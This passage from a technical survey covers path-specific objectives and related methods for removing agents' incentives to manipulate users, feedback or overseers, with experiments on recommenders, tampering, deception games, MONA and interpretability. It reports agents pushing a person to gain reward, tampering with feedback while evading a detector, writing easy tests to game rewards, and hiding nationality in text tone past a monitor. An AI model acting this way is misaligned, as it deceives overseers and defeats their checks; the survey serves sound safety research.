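|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Reward 1, episode ends | Reward 1, episode ends |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, episode ends |
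| Push the person | Person falls into the river, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

A standard agent pushes the person into the river, takes the short way and earns 10. The path-specific agent treats the person's position as delicate state and uses the fixed-state baseline, so it scores every action as if the person stayed where they are now. In that calculation, pushing doesn't open the short way, so the agent takes the long way and earns 1. A second score, hidden from the agents, subtracts 11 for a push. On that score, the standard agent gets −1 and the path-specific agent gets 1.

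They then gave the path-specific agent a 10 per cent chance of acting at random at each step, so that it sometimes pushed the person by accident. Once the person is in the river, the baseline puts the person in the river too, and the agent takes the short way. It averaged 1.43, or 0.9 on the hidden score. (The payoffs alone imply about 1.30 if the random action can be any of the three, and 1.45 if it is always one of the other two.)

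Farquhar and colleagues consider this flexibility desirable in many cases, since the agent responds to the actual state of the world. But the agent has no reason to avoid accidents either. A trainer who compared several such agents by average reward would prefer the clumsy one, which earns 1.43, to the careful one, which earns 1. Selecting agents this way could therefore restore an incentive that the objective had removed.

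### Selection can reveal a hidden incentive

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) had already studied this kind of problem in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. A recommender that learns only from present errors usually ignores what it could gain by making users more predictable. Krueger and colleagues called such an incentive hidden and asked what would reveal it.

They mainly suspected population-based training, in which several copies of a program learn side by side. Every few steps, the trainer replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and slightly alters settings such as the learning rate.

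In one test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting gains an agent half a point now and loses it a whole point in the next round, so an agent trained only on its present reward should always defect. If it cooperates, something in the training is rewarding it for giving up points now to gain more later. This is harmless in the game, but a recommender trained the same way could change its users to increase its future reward.

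Agents trained in the ordinary way defected. Population-based training with large populations often failed by producing cooperators, although each agent's own learning still ignored the future. Q-learning without any selection also failed in three runs out of five, with agents cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. A Q-learner mostly repeats its last action, so when it cooperates, it has usually cooperated on the previous move too, and the algorithm credits the current move with a reward that the previous one earned.

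Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners through copies of the environment so that one learner's investment benefits another. This reduced cooperation to nearly the ordinary level in most settings, but it remained as high as 20 per cent with ten learners and selection at every step.

Context swapping did not work in the simulated recommender, where showing users an article raises their interest in its topic and users who like what they see come back more often. With 20 learners and selection every ten steps, population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further. When recommenders of equal accuracy were compared, the extra change appeared only among those that were right more than 60 per cent of the time.

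Farquhar and colleagues explain the failure by treating context swapping as an imperfect policy baseline. Each learner eventually returns to an environment it has already influenced, so swapping weakens the incentive without removing it. The copies also drift apart over time, whereas a proper baseline starts afresh from the state in which the agent acts.

### Preferences drift more slowly but still drift

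Farquhar and colleagues then tried path-specific objectives in the same simulation, with 10 types of user, 10 types of article, 20 environments and 100 random seeds. Each run lasted 2,000 steps, with selection every ten steps. They treated users' preferences as delicate and users' loyalty as robust, reasoning that a recommender may fairly win loyalty through good service.

The objective entered only at the selection stage. Each recommender still learned from clicks by gradient descent, but the trainer compared recommenders by how they would have done with substituted preferences. The three baselines filled these in as follows:

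- **Fixed state:** the preferences users had at the start.
- **Policy baseline:** the preferences users would have developed if a program had picked articles at random.
- **State baseline:** preferences in which each user type's favourite topic becomes slightly more of a favourite at every step.

All three slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts, with the policy baseline doing marginally better. Accuracy hardly fell, loyalty changed as fast as before, and training took less than 15 per cent longer. Context swapping looked good early on because it slowed learning. By the end it had made the recommenders more accurate, and preferences had drifted further than with no remedy.

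No method stopped the drift, and even random recommendations caused some. Stability fails because the simulated users become more interested in whatever they see, so every recommender changes them. An accurate recommender changes them more because it keeps showing them the same topics. The path-specific objective can remove only the drift that comes from selecting recommenders for the changes they make in users.

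It is unclear how much of the drift would remain with real users, because Krueger and colleagues programmed the simulated users' interest to always grow, while real people also get bored. Farquhar and colleagues also could not use a hidden score, as they had in the ice cream experiment, because they did not know which preferences users ought to end up with.

### Manipulation without an incentive

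A comment on Armstrong and Gorman's forum post *Counterfactual control incentives* gives a case where removing the incentive works well. A website suggests five posts in turn, and readers leave at the first link they don't follow. They follow a link to a cat post half the time. They follow the first panda link only 40 per cent of the time, but reading that post makes them so fond of pandas that they follow every later panda link.

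Five panda posts therefore earn an average of 0.4 × 5 = 2 clicks, and five cat posts earn about 0.97. If the agent scores the posts using readers' original opinions, every panda link has a 40 per cent chance of being clicked and the five together earn only 0.66 clicks, so the agent shows cat posts.

Armstrong and Gorman's own example is less encouraging. In it, a game company's program chooses opponents for new players, who tend to buy whatever weapon has just beaten them. The longsword and the mace are equally good, but the mace costs more. To remove the incentive to mislead players, the company scores each match by what the player would buy if their ranking of the weapons had not changed.

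But a player who loses to a mace also learns how to use one. In the company's data, every player who has learned to use a mace also ranks it higher, so a model that attributes purchases to the ranking and a model that attributes them to the skill fit the data equally well. For players with their original ranking, the first model predicts that they buy the longsword, and the second predicts that they buy the mace. An agent that relies on the second model will keep choosing opponents with maces, as if nobody had changed the objective.

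Here the company has filled in the right ranking, but its model wrongly predicts what players with that ranking would do. An experiment could help, for instance by teaching players to use a mace without letting them lose to one. Waiting for such players to appear on their own is riskier, because they may be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who never notices how powerful weapons are and buys the mace for its looks. The program might then choose everyone's opponents based on what artists do.

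### Predicting how a recommender will change its users

Since removing the incentive does not guarantee that preferences stay put, a designer may want to know how far a recommender would move them before releasing it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose a way to estimate this from past interactions:

1. Train a network to infer each user's current preferences from the articles that the user has seen and chosen so far.
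2. Let the new recommender pick the next set of articles, and use the inferred preferences to simulate the user's choice.
3. Add that choice to the user's history and repeat.
4. Compare the resulting preferences with a "safe" course of change, such as the one users would follow with random recommendations.

To measure the distance in step 4, they compare how engaging the chosen articles are under the users' new preferences with how engaging the same articles would have been under the safe ones. This is a nested counterfactual, but not quite the path-specific score, because the users still choose the articles based on their changed preferences.

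In a simulation, the network predicted changes in preferences almost as well as a calculation that used the true rules. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning for long-term engagement pushed users' preferences towards one spot in the possible range. A myopic recommender, which considers only the next click, did the same, but less strongly. The long-term recommender did 35 per cent worse on the safety measure than the myopic one, which did 40 per cent worse than a recommender penalised for departing from the safe course.

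The myopic recommender is the most informative of these for path-specific objectives because it changes users' preferences even though its objective doesn't reward this. The penalty is an impact measure, and Carroll and colleagues accept that it will also discourage some harmless changes. Their method also assumes a known rule for how preferences lead to choices, which would be hard to justify for real users.

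### Tampering with feedback

If the delicate state is the feedback itself, researchers can at least count how often an agent interferes with it. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) counted this interference in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, using a three-dimensional world where an agent collects apples. The agent's feedback is recorded as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can move.

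Experiments with simulated agents have tested decoupled approval, in which a supervisor scores an action sampled separately from the one the agent takes. Suppose gathering apples deserves a score of 1 and pushing a block deserves 0, but a push adds 10 to whatever feedback arrives next. An agent that gets feedback on the action it has just taken will learn to push, because pushing earns 10 and gathering earns 1. With decoupling, a push adds 10 whichever action the supervisor is scoring, so it raises the average feedback for both actions equally and gathering stays one point ahead.

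| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard rewards with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard rewards that the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

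Most of the reduction in tampering came from using an agent that looked only one step ahead and got approval for single actions. Decoupling then cut the remaining tampering by more than half. With policy gradients, the tampering rate fell to 6 per cent, the same as for an agent that had nothing to gain from moving the blocks and presumably bumped into them by accident.

The detector was a network trained to recognise tampering, and the agent lost reward whenever it fired. The detector worked on an agent that had not trained against it, ending 98 per cent of that agent's episodes. But the agent that trained against it learned to tamper without setting it off by moving each block a little at a time. This is good evidence for removing an incentive where possible instead of punishing the behaviour, though most of the figures come from only two training runs per method.

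The supervisor in these experiments was another network, trained with access to the true rewards, so its feedback could account for the long-run results of each action. The proof that decoupling works also assumes that tampering shifts the feedback on every action by the same amount. This could hold if a recommender made its users more generous with all their ratings. But if it gave them a taste for inflammatory articles, their approval would rise for those articles in particular, and decoupled approval would reinforce showing them.

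### Honest and deceptive messages use the same route

An agent can also gain by misleading somebody. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) tested path-specific objectives in two small games. In the first, a player is strong nine times out of ten and must either defend or retreat. The opponent sees the move but not the player's strength, and wants to attack only a weak player. The player gets 2 points for escaping attack and 1 point for making the move that suits its strength (defending if strong, retreating if weak).

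The player's best policy is to always defend, since a weak player gets 2 points by bluffing and 1 by retreating honestly. The path-specific objective cuts the arrow from the player's move to the opponent's decision, so a weak player gains nothing by bluffing and retreats. The player's average score falls only from 2.9 to 2.8.

In the second game, the agent sees a number from 0 to 2 and sends a report to a partner, who has to guess the number. The agent scores when the guess is right, but one time in ten it would score more from a particular wrong guess. The report affects the score only through the partner's guess. When the researchers cut that path, every report scored the same and the agent learned nothing.

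No other choice of arrows would have helped, because true and false reports follow the same causal path. A path-specific objective that rules out deceiving someone also rules out informing and teaching them, unless the designer can find separate variables for each.

Sahbane and colleagues had more success with a shield, which starts from a policy known to be honest and replaces it with a better one only after checking every possible situation for deception. The shield found the best honest policy in both games. These games were small enough to check every situation, but the researchers expect this to become intractable in larger ones.

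A designer may also want to check whether a trained agent is still trying to influence an outcome. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, suggest guaranteeing the outcome and watching whether the agent changes its behaviour. They apply this to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the coin normally lies at the right-hand end of each level. An agent trained on these levels kept running to the end even with a coin directly in front of it, so getting the coin could not fully explain its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in many places did not keep running to the end.

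The ice-cream agents would be easy to test in this way. If the person is certain to be in the river anyway, the standard agent no longer pushes, which shows that it pushed to get the person into the river. In general, though, the test assumes that the tester and the agent have the same causal model of the situation.

### What a simulator assumes about chance

The ice-cream world has no randomness apart from the agent's slips, so the question of what would have happened after a different action has only one answer. Most simulators involve chance, and two programs in an earlier example gave different scores even though they matched in every experiment. One of them used an odd rule, but an example in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) shows that ordinary programming choices can have the same effect.

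Translated to a recommender, their example has two feeds that lead users to read about one of four topics, with these probabilities:

| | Topic 1 | Topic 2 | Topic 3 | Topic 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed 0 (default) | 25% | 25% | 30% | 20% |
| Feed 1 | 0% | 25% | 25% | 50% |

A common way to choose a topic at random is to divide the interval from 0 to 1 into one segment per topic, with lengths equal to the topics' probabilities, then draw a number between 0 and 1 and pick the topic whose segment contains it. The order of the segments doesn't affect how often users read about each topic, but it can change what a particular user would have read with a different feed. For example, a user who draws 0.3 reads about topic 2 with feed 0. With feed 1, that user would have read about topic 3 if the order were 1, 2, 3, 4, but about topic 4 if it were 1, 2, 4, 3.

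Oberst and Sontag find the first answer counterintuitive, because feed 1 leaves topic 2 as likely as before and makes topic 3 less likely. They propose a rule called counterfactual stability: a switch of feeds can move a user from topic i to topic j only if it multiplies the probability of j by more than that of i. A Gumbel-max model obeys this rule. It chooses the topic with the largest value of

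log pⱼ + gⱼ

where pⱼ is the probability of topic j with the given feed, and gⱼ is random noise from a Gumbel distribution, drawn separately for each topic and kept the same when the feed changes. By this model, 77 per cent of the users who read about topic 2 with feed 0 would do so with feed 1 as well, and the other 23 per cent would switch to topic 4.

To see how this affects training, suppose that users come to like whatever topic they read about, and that they click if their articles match the topic they like. Everyone then clicks with either feed. But if the objective forbids the pathway through users' tastes, feed 0 scores 1 and feed 1 scores the share of users who would read about the same topic with both feeds. Suppose also that feed 1 brings in advertising worth 0.6 clicks per user.

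| Simulator | Score of feed 1 | With advertising | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.20 | 0.80 | Feed 0 |
| Topics in the order 1, 2, 4, 3 | 0.45 | 1.05 | Feed 1 |
| Gumbel-max | 0.60 | 1.20 | Feed 1 |

The three simulators give the same results for every experiment that sets the feed, the topic or the taste, and none gives the agent an incentive to change anyone's tastes. Yet the feed the agent runs depends on the order in which a programmer happened to list the topics.

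Counterfactual stability is a reasonable principle, but Oberst and Sontag stress that data cannot confirm it. In the earlier two-model example, it selects model 2, as noise monotonicity did. That choice would be wrong for users who find feed 1 engaging for the same reasons they find feed 0 boring.

Fixing the noise also does not make the rest of a simulator accurate. Oberst and Sontag tested their model on a sepsis treatment policy learned from data on 1,000 simulated patients that omitted glucose levels and diabetes. The policy was worse than the one the simulated doctors had followed, but the counterfactual calculation, like the standard methods, rated it better. The calculation still helped find the mistake by identifying patients who had died but whom the policy would supposedly have saved. The record of one of them showed that the policy would have stopped treatment while glucose was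 dangerously low.

Reusing the same random seed for both feeds does not avoid the choice. Many programs take all their random numbers from a single sequence. If feed 1 makes the program use one more number than feed 0 does, every later event for that user gets a different number, and the two runs no longer describe the same person. A designer can instead give each mechanism its own noise and train the agent in several simulators that agree on all the experiments. In the example with four topics, the agent makes the same choice in all three simulators if the advertising is worth less than 0.4 clicks per user or more than 0.8.

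## Experiments with language models

A language model acts by producing text, which has effects only through whatever reads it: a user, a grading program, or the same model at its next step. In the reporting game of Sahbane and colleagues, cutting the causal pathway through the reader's beliefs left the agent with no reason to write anything useful. A designer can instead try to cut the pathway at a different point, or only measure the influence that passes through it.

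### Does the model write for its effect on the reader?

Ward and colleagues test for intention by guaranteeing an outcome and checking whether the agent changes its behaviour. They tried this test on OpenAI's GPT-4. A user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and the model told the user to call for help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, the model recommended the aspirin. By this test, GPT-4 gave its first answer in order to get the user to seek help.

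The test gave a strange result when a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, into English. GPT-4 translated them, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, this result means that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have alerted the model to what the text was about, or made it weigh harmlessness more heavily. Often the only way to guarantee an outcome in a conversation is to mention it, and mentioning it can change other things besides the outcome.

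*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) finds that which response a model prefers depends on what the recipient of the message knows and on the persona and objectives in the prompt. But a profit-maximising persona made the model conceal more even when concealment worked against the persona's stated objective. The experiments therefore don't show that the model itself has a deceptive objective. Path-specific objectives can remove a reward for misleading readers, but not a habit of concealment that comes with a role.

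### Training on one step at a time

An objective that looks only one step ahead has no recanting witness, but it ignores all later rewards. *MONA*, which Google DeepMind researchers published in January 2025, makes up for this with a forecast. The score for each action is

immediate reward + overseer's forecast of the action's future usefulness

Ordinary reinforcement learning would add the rewards that arrive later. MONA leaves them out, so the agent gains nothing from setting up a later reward unless the overseer already thinks the step is good.

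Suppose a model first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Thorough tests and easy tests both earn 0.9 for being correct. The model's program then passes 60 per cent of the thorough tests but all of the easy ones. Ordinary training scores the thorough tests at 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 and the easy ones at 1.9, so the model learns to write easy tests. With MONA both score 0.9, which removes the advantage of easy tests but doesn't favour thorough ones unless the overseer gives credit for them in its forecast.

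A path-specific objective would require an estimate of what would have happened later under the default action. MONA needs no such estimate because its score excludes later events, which removes the causal path through them. The overseer's forecast can be wrong without restoring the incentive to influence those events, as long as it doesn't depend on what the action goes on to cause.

The researchers tried a task like this with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from 2024. A second model graded the tests for validity and correctness but not for coverage. The researchers ran each training method ten times. Models trained the ordinary way wrote trivially easy tests and earned high rewards, but their programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. Models trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better programs. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had told the model that it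 was a bad programmer and should write incorrect solutions, so the gain may differ in size in normal use.

In their second task, the model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decides on the loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality. In the synthetic data, whether an applicant's cash flow is positive or negative predicts the correct decision 70 per cent of the time, while nationality predicts it every time. Ordinary training produced models that almost never triggered the monitor but scored higher than is possible without knowing the nationality. They had learned to encode it in the tone of the rewritten text, making the same finances sound worse for an English applicant than for a Welsh one.

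To confirm this, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application. The ordinarily trained models' decisions became much less accurate, while the MONA models' decisions hardly changed. Every route from nationality to the decision is forbidden here, so the researchers could measure the total effect without separating the routes.

It is less clear that the monitor taught the models to hide anything. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, but the ordinarily trained model still encoded nationality secretly. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training.

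### What MONA costs and what it leaves open

MONA does not prevent cheating that takes only one step. In the programming task, a model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. MONA also does not stop a chatbot from flattering its users in a single reply, and the agent still has an incentive to manipulate the overseer into approving its current action. Designers therefore have to choose steps small enough for the overseer to judge.

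MONA also misses good plans that the overseer does not understand. The researchers mention a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that experts took for a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. A system trained with MONA would probably not have learned that move. The researchers advised against using MONA on early-2025 systems, for which they thought monitoring was enough, and proposed it for much more capable ones.

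If designers try to improve the forecast by looking at what actually happens, the model being trained can influence the forecast. In the loan task, the researchers had a frozen copy of the model make the decision from each summary and used that decision as the forecast. The model being trained learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the frozen copy responded to that tone.

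A forecast can leak hidden information even when nobody computes it from real outcomes. If the overseer relied on a prediction market, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why. The researchers consider it safer for the overseer to judge how useful the action looks, without seeing what the agent does next.

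*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) follows up on the problem of building the forecast, but only in a small grid game. The agent is meant to push one box into a hole, but it can score twice by blocking a camera. In data released with the original work, the agent cheated in 91.5 per cent of episodes under ordinary training and behaved as intended in 7.7 per cent. Under MONA it never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9 per cent. Heath confirmed these figures from the released data, without repeating the full training runs.

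Heath then replaced the perfect forecast with one that a program had learned from examples. The best agent with a learned forecast never cheated, but it did what the designer intended in only 11.9 per cent of episodes and failed at the task in nearly all the rest. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original. An agent that can hardly play the game has little opportunity to cheat, so this result is weak evidence about whether learned forecasts are safe.

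### Auditing the paths from a persona to an answer

Researchers also use language models to simulate people. They give the model a persona, such as a user who likes taking risks, and ask it to make choices as that user. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether changing one trait changes only the choices that trait should affect.

The researchers label each path from persona to answer as admissible (permitted) or forbidden. For example, a risk-loving persona is allowed to affect a choice between investments through the user's attitude to risk, but it should not affect the choice between an orange phone case and a grey one. They leave ambiguous cases out of their main results.

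In the phone case, there is no admissible path from the persona to the choice, so any effect the persona has on the choice is through forbidden paths. The total effect therefore equals the forbidden effect, and the researchers can measure it by changing the persona and comparing the answers, without a nested counterfactual. Hidden common causes don't bias the comparison because the researchers assign the persona themselves.

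This argument depends on the labels, because if liking risk is part of liking bright colours, some of the measured effect is legitimate. Ren and colleagues deal with this by specifying the intended user in advance. In their main test, the rule for each simulated situation gives risk no influence on colour, and the prompt can also state the user's colour preference. The audit therefore measures whether a model follows the specification, not how real people's tastes are related.

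The main test covered 477 such situations, some about risk and colour and others about patience and sound. The researchers counted a situation as affected if changing the persona moved the probabilities of the two answers by more than 15 percentage points. The ranges cover five models with 24 to 32 billion parameters:

| What the prompt states about the unrelated preference | Situations affected |
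|---|---|
| The user prefers one option | 0–3.6% |
| The user has no preference | 37.7–76.3% |

The models could usually report the prompt's contents correctly, including that the user had no colour preference, but they could still choose differently when the attitude to risk changed.

Many choices are influenced through both permitted and forbidden paths, and the total effect alone does not show how much each contributes. Ren and colleagues asked models to choose between a volatile fund and a stable one, and put random colour labels on the brochures. The prompt said that the colours were random and that the user had no colour preference. When the volatile fund had the vivid label, changing the persona from cautious to risk-loving raised the probability of choosing that fund by an average of 95.0 percentage points. With the labels swapped, the average increase was 69.5 points. The difference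 between the two increases was large in three of the five models and close to zero in the other two.

Averaging over both arrangements does not recover the admissible effect. In four models, the average was less than 90 per cent of the effect without colour labels. The labels changed how strongly the persona affected the choice, so their influence did not cancel out.

Ren and colleagues present their measurements as proxies and don't claim to have identified a natural path-specific effect. Identifying one would require knowing what a model would choose with the new persona's attitude to risk but the old persona's colour associations. The researchers can't observe either variable, and they could not test the assumptions needed to combine them. They rely on the total effect only where they have ruled out every admissible path.

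They also looked for the forbidden influence inside the models. Most of it arrived while the model was comparing the options and attending to the persona's description, through much the same components as the permitted influence. Blocking this route cut the unwanted shifts by 72 to 88 per cent, but left only about 3 per cent of the persona's intended effect on choices. Blocking only the most important fifth of the components involved reduced the average unwanted shift from 0.328 to 0.096 and left about half of the intended effect.

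Stating a definite colour preference worked differently. It left the pathway from the persona to the answer open, but pushed the model so strongly towards one colour that the persona could hardly change the answer.

### Computing path-specific effects inside a network

Researchers can read and set every intermediate value inside a network. The models in these experiments are transformers. Each layer reads from a running total, called the residual stream, and adds its result to it. An attention head is a component that brings in information from earlier words. Its output can affect the final prediction either directly through the residual stream or by changing what later components do.

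*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) introduced path patching to separate these routes. To measure the effect of one head on the output through a particular later component:

1. Run the network on an original text and on an altered text, and save the output of every head.
2. Run it on the original text again, but give the chosen head its value from the altered text and hold all the other heads at their original values. Record what the later component now receives or computes.
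3. Run the original text once more, with only that later component set to the recorded value, and see how the output changes.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. They copy every part of the network that the paths share, so that each path has its own copy of the input. They note that the result is a deterministic version of Pearl's path-specific effect.

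A recanting witness is no obstacle here. Take a network with two components, f₀ and f₁, whose output is

y = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

Let f₀(x) = x and f₁(z) = z². Changing the input from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 2² + 1 + 1 = 6. If only the path from the input through f₀ to f₁ is forbidden, f₁ receives f₀'s default value of 0, while the output still receives f₀'s new value of 1 directly. The output is then (0 + 1)² + 1 + 1 = 3, so the effect along the permitted paths is 3.

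The component f₀ is a recanting witness, but a researcher can run it twice and use both of its values. The probabilities for the next word involve no chance once the text and the network are fixed, so there is no unknown pairing to estimate. (Sampling whole sentences brings chance back, along with the assumptions about noise that simulators need.)

Exact effects can still be hard to summarise. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied how a small two-layer transformer continues a phrase that appeared earlier in the text. The standard explanation involves only a few paths and, by their measure, accounted for 28.2 per cent of the behaviour. Adding more paths raised this to 48.6 per cent.

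### Two exact answers that disagree

Researchers often use a simpler technique, activation patching, which replaces a component's whole output instead of following one path. They can put the component's new value into a run on the default text, or put its default value into a run on the new text. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that these measure different effects, and that the difference is an interaction like the one in the feed example. The table compares the feed example with one attention head in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019:

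| | Opinion in the feed example | Attention head in GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| New value added to the default run | 16 − 12 = 4 | 2.575 |
| Default value put into the new run | 30 − 20 = 10 | 0.294 |
| Interaction | 6 | −2.281 |

The head helps the model choose which of two names correctly completes a sentence. Its figures measure the change in the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. Among the network's 144 heads, it ranks first in importance by the first measure and twelfth by the second. Other heads, which detect that a name has appeared twice, have almost no effect when added to the default run because they depend on heads that are inactive there.

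How much the two rankings agree depends on the texts. When the altered text swapped the names, the rank correlation in GPT-2 small was 0.92, where 1 means identical rankings. When the altered text used unrelated names, the correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium. On a task about which of two years comes later, it was 0.10 in GPT-2 XL.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues link the problem to recanting witnesses, because every component in a transformer has a path that bypasses it. But the feed example has the same interaction without a recanting witness. Both effects are known exactly in that example, and the disagreement comes from the choice of default.

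Removing several components at once adds further interactions. Vaidvanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of the 26 heads that earlier work had identified as responsible for the name task, and the preference for the right name fell by 4.75. Replacing all 144 heads lowered it by 3.68. The other 118 heads raise the preference for the right name when the 26 are intact and lower it when the 26 are replaced. A designer who wanted to remove a forbidden influence by disabling components would have to test them together, since their separate effects may not predict their combined effect.

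*Causally-Enhanced Reinforcement Policy Optimization* (2025) uses an approximate path effect in training. It rewards a model for answering correctly, for letting the prompt influence its reasoning, and for letting the prompt and reasoning influence its answer. To estimate the prompt's direct effect on the answer, it measures how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the prompt, then subtracts the part that points in the same direction as the effect through the reasoning. This also removes any direct influence that points in that direction. The method takes much less computation than patching every path, but it is not exact.

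### Why the calculation stops at the text

Path patching can show how a trait in the prompt changes the probability of the next word, but not how the finished text changes a reader's opinions, because the reader is not part of the network. A designer who knew every number in a recommender's program would therefore still face the recanting witness problem in its users.

Separating the routes inside the model does not separate them in the reader either. Two components may contribute to the same sentence, one because it is informative and the other because it is persuasive, but the user reads the sentence as a whole. Removing the persuasive component would close a route by design, which would not measure the path-specific effect.

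A designer could replace the user with a language model that simulates one, since every value inside the model can be set. The resulting effect would be exact for the simulated user. But the designer would have to find the values that represent the user's opinion and hold them at their default while everything else responded to the feed. Telling the model that the opinion is unchanged may not be enough. In the persona audit, models correctly reported that a user had no colour preference but then chose a colour based on the user's attitude to risk.

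## Evidence from decisions about people

Researchers have applied pathway restrictions to records of people, mainly to choose medical treatments and to make predictions fairer. These records don't show how a patient would have behaved on a different drug, so this work depends on the untestable assumptions that path patching inside a network avoids.

### Choosing HIV drugs for their chemical effect

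Patients tend to skip doses of toxic drugs, as in Shpitser's HIV example, so the drug that gets the best results in ordinary practice may be a weaker one that is easier to take. In *Estimation of Personalized Effects Associated With Causal Pathways*, Nabi, Kanki and Shpitser (2018) looked for treatment rules that maximise only the drug's chemical effect, with toxicity and adherence held at the levels they would have under a reference treatment.

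They used records of more than 50,000 patients in Nigeria who had never had HIV treatment before. Each patient started on one of five standard drug combinations and had a check-up every six months. The outcome was the logarithm of the patient's CD4 count, a measure of how well the immune system is working. For a single decision, the graph is the one from the feed example with background features added:

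```
permitted:   A (drug) ──► Y (CD4 count)
forbidden:   A (drug) ──► M (toxicity, adherence) ──► Y
background:  W (age, sex, earlier tests) ──► A, M, Y
```

A rule f chooses a drug from a patient's background features. If a′ is the reference treatment, the rule's score is

E[Y(f(W), M(a′))] = Σ E(Y | A=f(w), M=m, W=w) · P(M=m | A=a′, W=w) · P(W=w)

where the sum runs over w and m. This is the mediation formula with a rule in place of a fixed action. It requires the independent-errors model, and no unmeasured trait may affect both the mediators and the CD4 count. That is a strong requirement. If patients' unmeasured general health affects both toxicity and CD4 counts, for example, the two form a recanting district and the score is not identifiable.

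Nabi and colleagues also studied two decisions, one at the start and one after six months. The first drug changes the six-month CD4 count, which can affect both the final count and how carefully the patient takes later doses. An objective that forbade every route through adherence would make the six-month count a recanting witness. Nabi and colleagues avoid this by cutting only the direct arrows from the drugs to toxicity and adherence. If a patient's improved health changes later adherence, the resulting gain or loss still counts towards the drug's score.

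### One decision or two

A single decision is easier to handle because there is no intermediate CD4 count to average over and no later choice to anticipate. Nabi and colleagues could also use two methods that they did not have for longer sequences. Value search tries simple rules, here CD4 thresholds from 100 to 1,000 in steps of 50, and keeps the one with the best estimated score. The estimate combines models of drug choice, the mediators and the outcome, and remains reliable in large samples if one of the three is wrong. G-estimation directly models how much better each drug's chemical effect is than the reference treatment's.

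For two decisions in sequence, they used the g-formula and Q-learning. The g-formula models every variable, finds the best second drug for each possible history, and then finds the best first drug given those later choices. Q-learning predicts the result of each choice without modelling every step, and gives more weight to patients whose toxicity and adherence were typical of the reference treatment.

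*Personalizing Path-Specific Effects* (2017) uses simulated patients to illustrate the difficulty of the earlier decision. Classifiers trained to reproduce the best choices were 99 per cent accurate for the second decision but at most 83 per cent accurate for the first, when they had only background information. The paper also proves that the scores of tailored rules are identifiable in strictly fewer cases than those of fixed actions. A rule that uses a feature brings that feature into the calculation, along with any hidden causes it shares with other variables.

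The table gives the estimated average log CD4 counts, with 95 per cent intervals. The actual average was 5.54 after six months, the endpoint for one decision, and 5.64 after a year, the endpoint for two decisions.

| Method | Decisions | Path-specific rule | Ordinary rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-formula | 2 | 6.89 (5.76–7.10) | 6.79 (5.68–6.90) |
| Q-learning | 2 | 7.34 (6.10–7.55) | 6.89 (5.82–7.12) |
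| Value search | 1 | 5.58 (5.54–5.62) | 5.56 (5.55–5.58) |
| G-estimation | 1 | 5.62 (5.50–5.67) | 5.79 (5.59–6.04) |

Nabi and colleagues conclude that rules aimed at the direct effect lead to better outcomes, but their table does not support this well. The intervals overlap for every method, and the ordinary rule does better under G-estimation. When the researchers held only adherence at its reference level, the g-formula estimate for the path-specific rule was 6.78, about the same as for the ordinary rule. The two-decision figures are also hard to believe. A log count of 5.64 corresponds to about 280 cells per cubic millimetre and 7.34 to about 1,540, which is above the normal range of 500 to 1,500, and a better choice among standard drugs is unlikely to have that large an effect.

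The two columns also describe different situations. A path-specific score predicts what would happen if patients had the toxicity and adherence of the reference treatment, but in ordinary practice they would have those of the drug they received. The best ordinary rule is by definition the best of its kind in ordinary practice, so a path-specific rule is useful mainly to a clinic that can control adherence, for example by supervising doses. The choice of objective can affect many patients. Value search put the threshold for changing drug groups at a CD4 count of 550 under the path-specific objective and 250 under the ordinary one.

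### Predictions that ignore unfair routes

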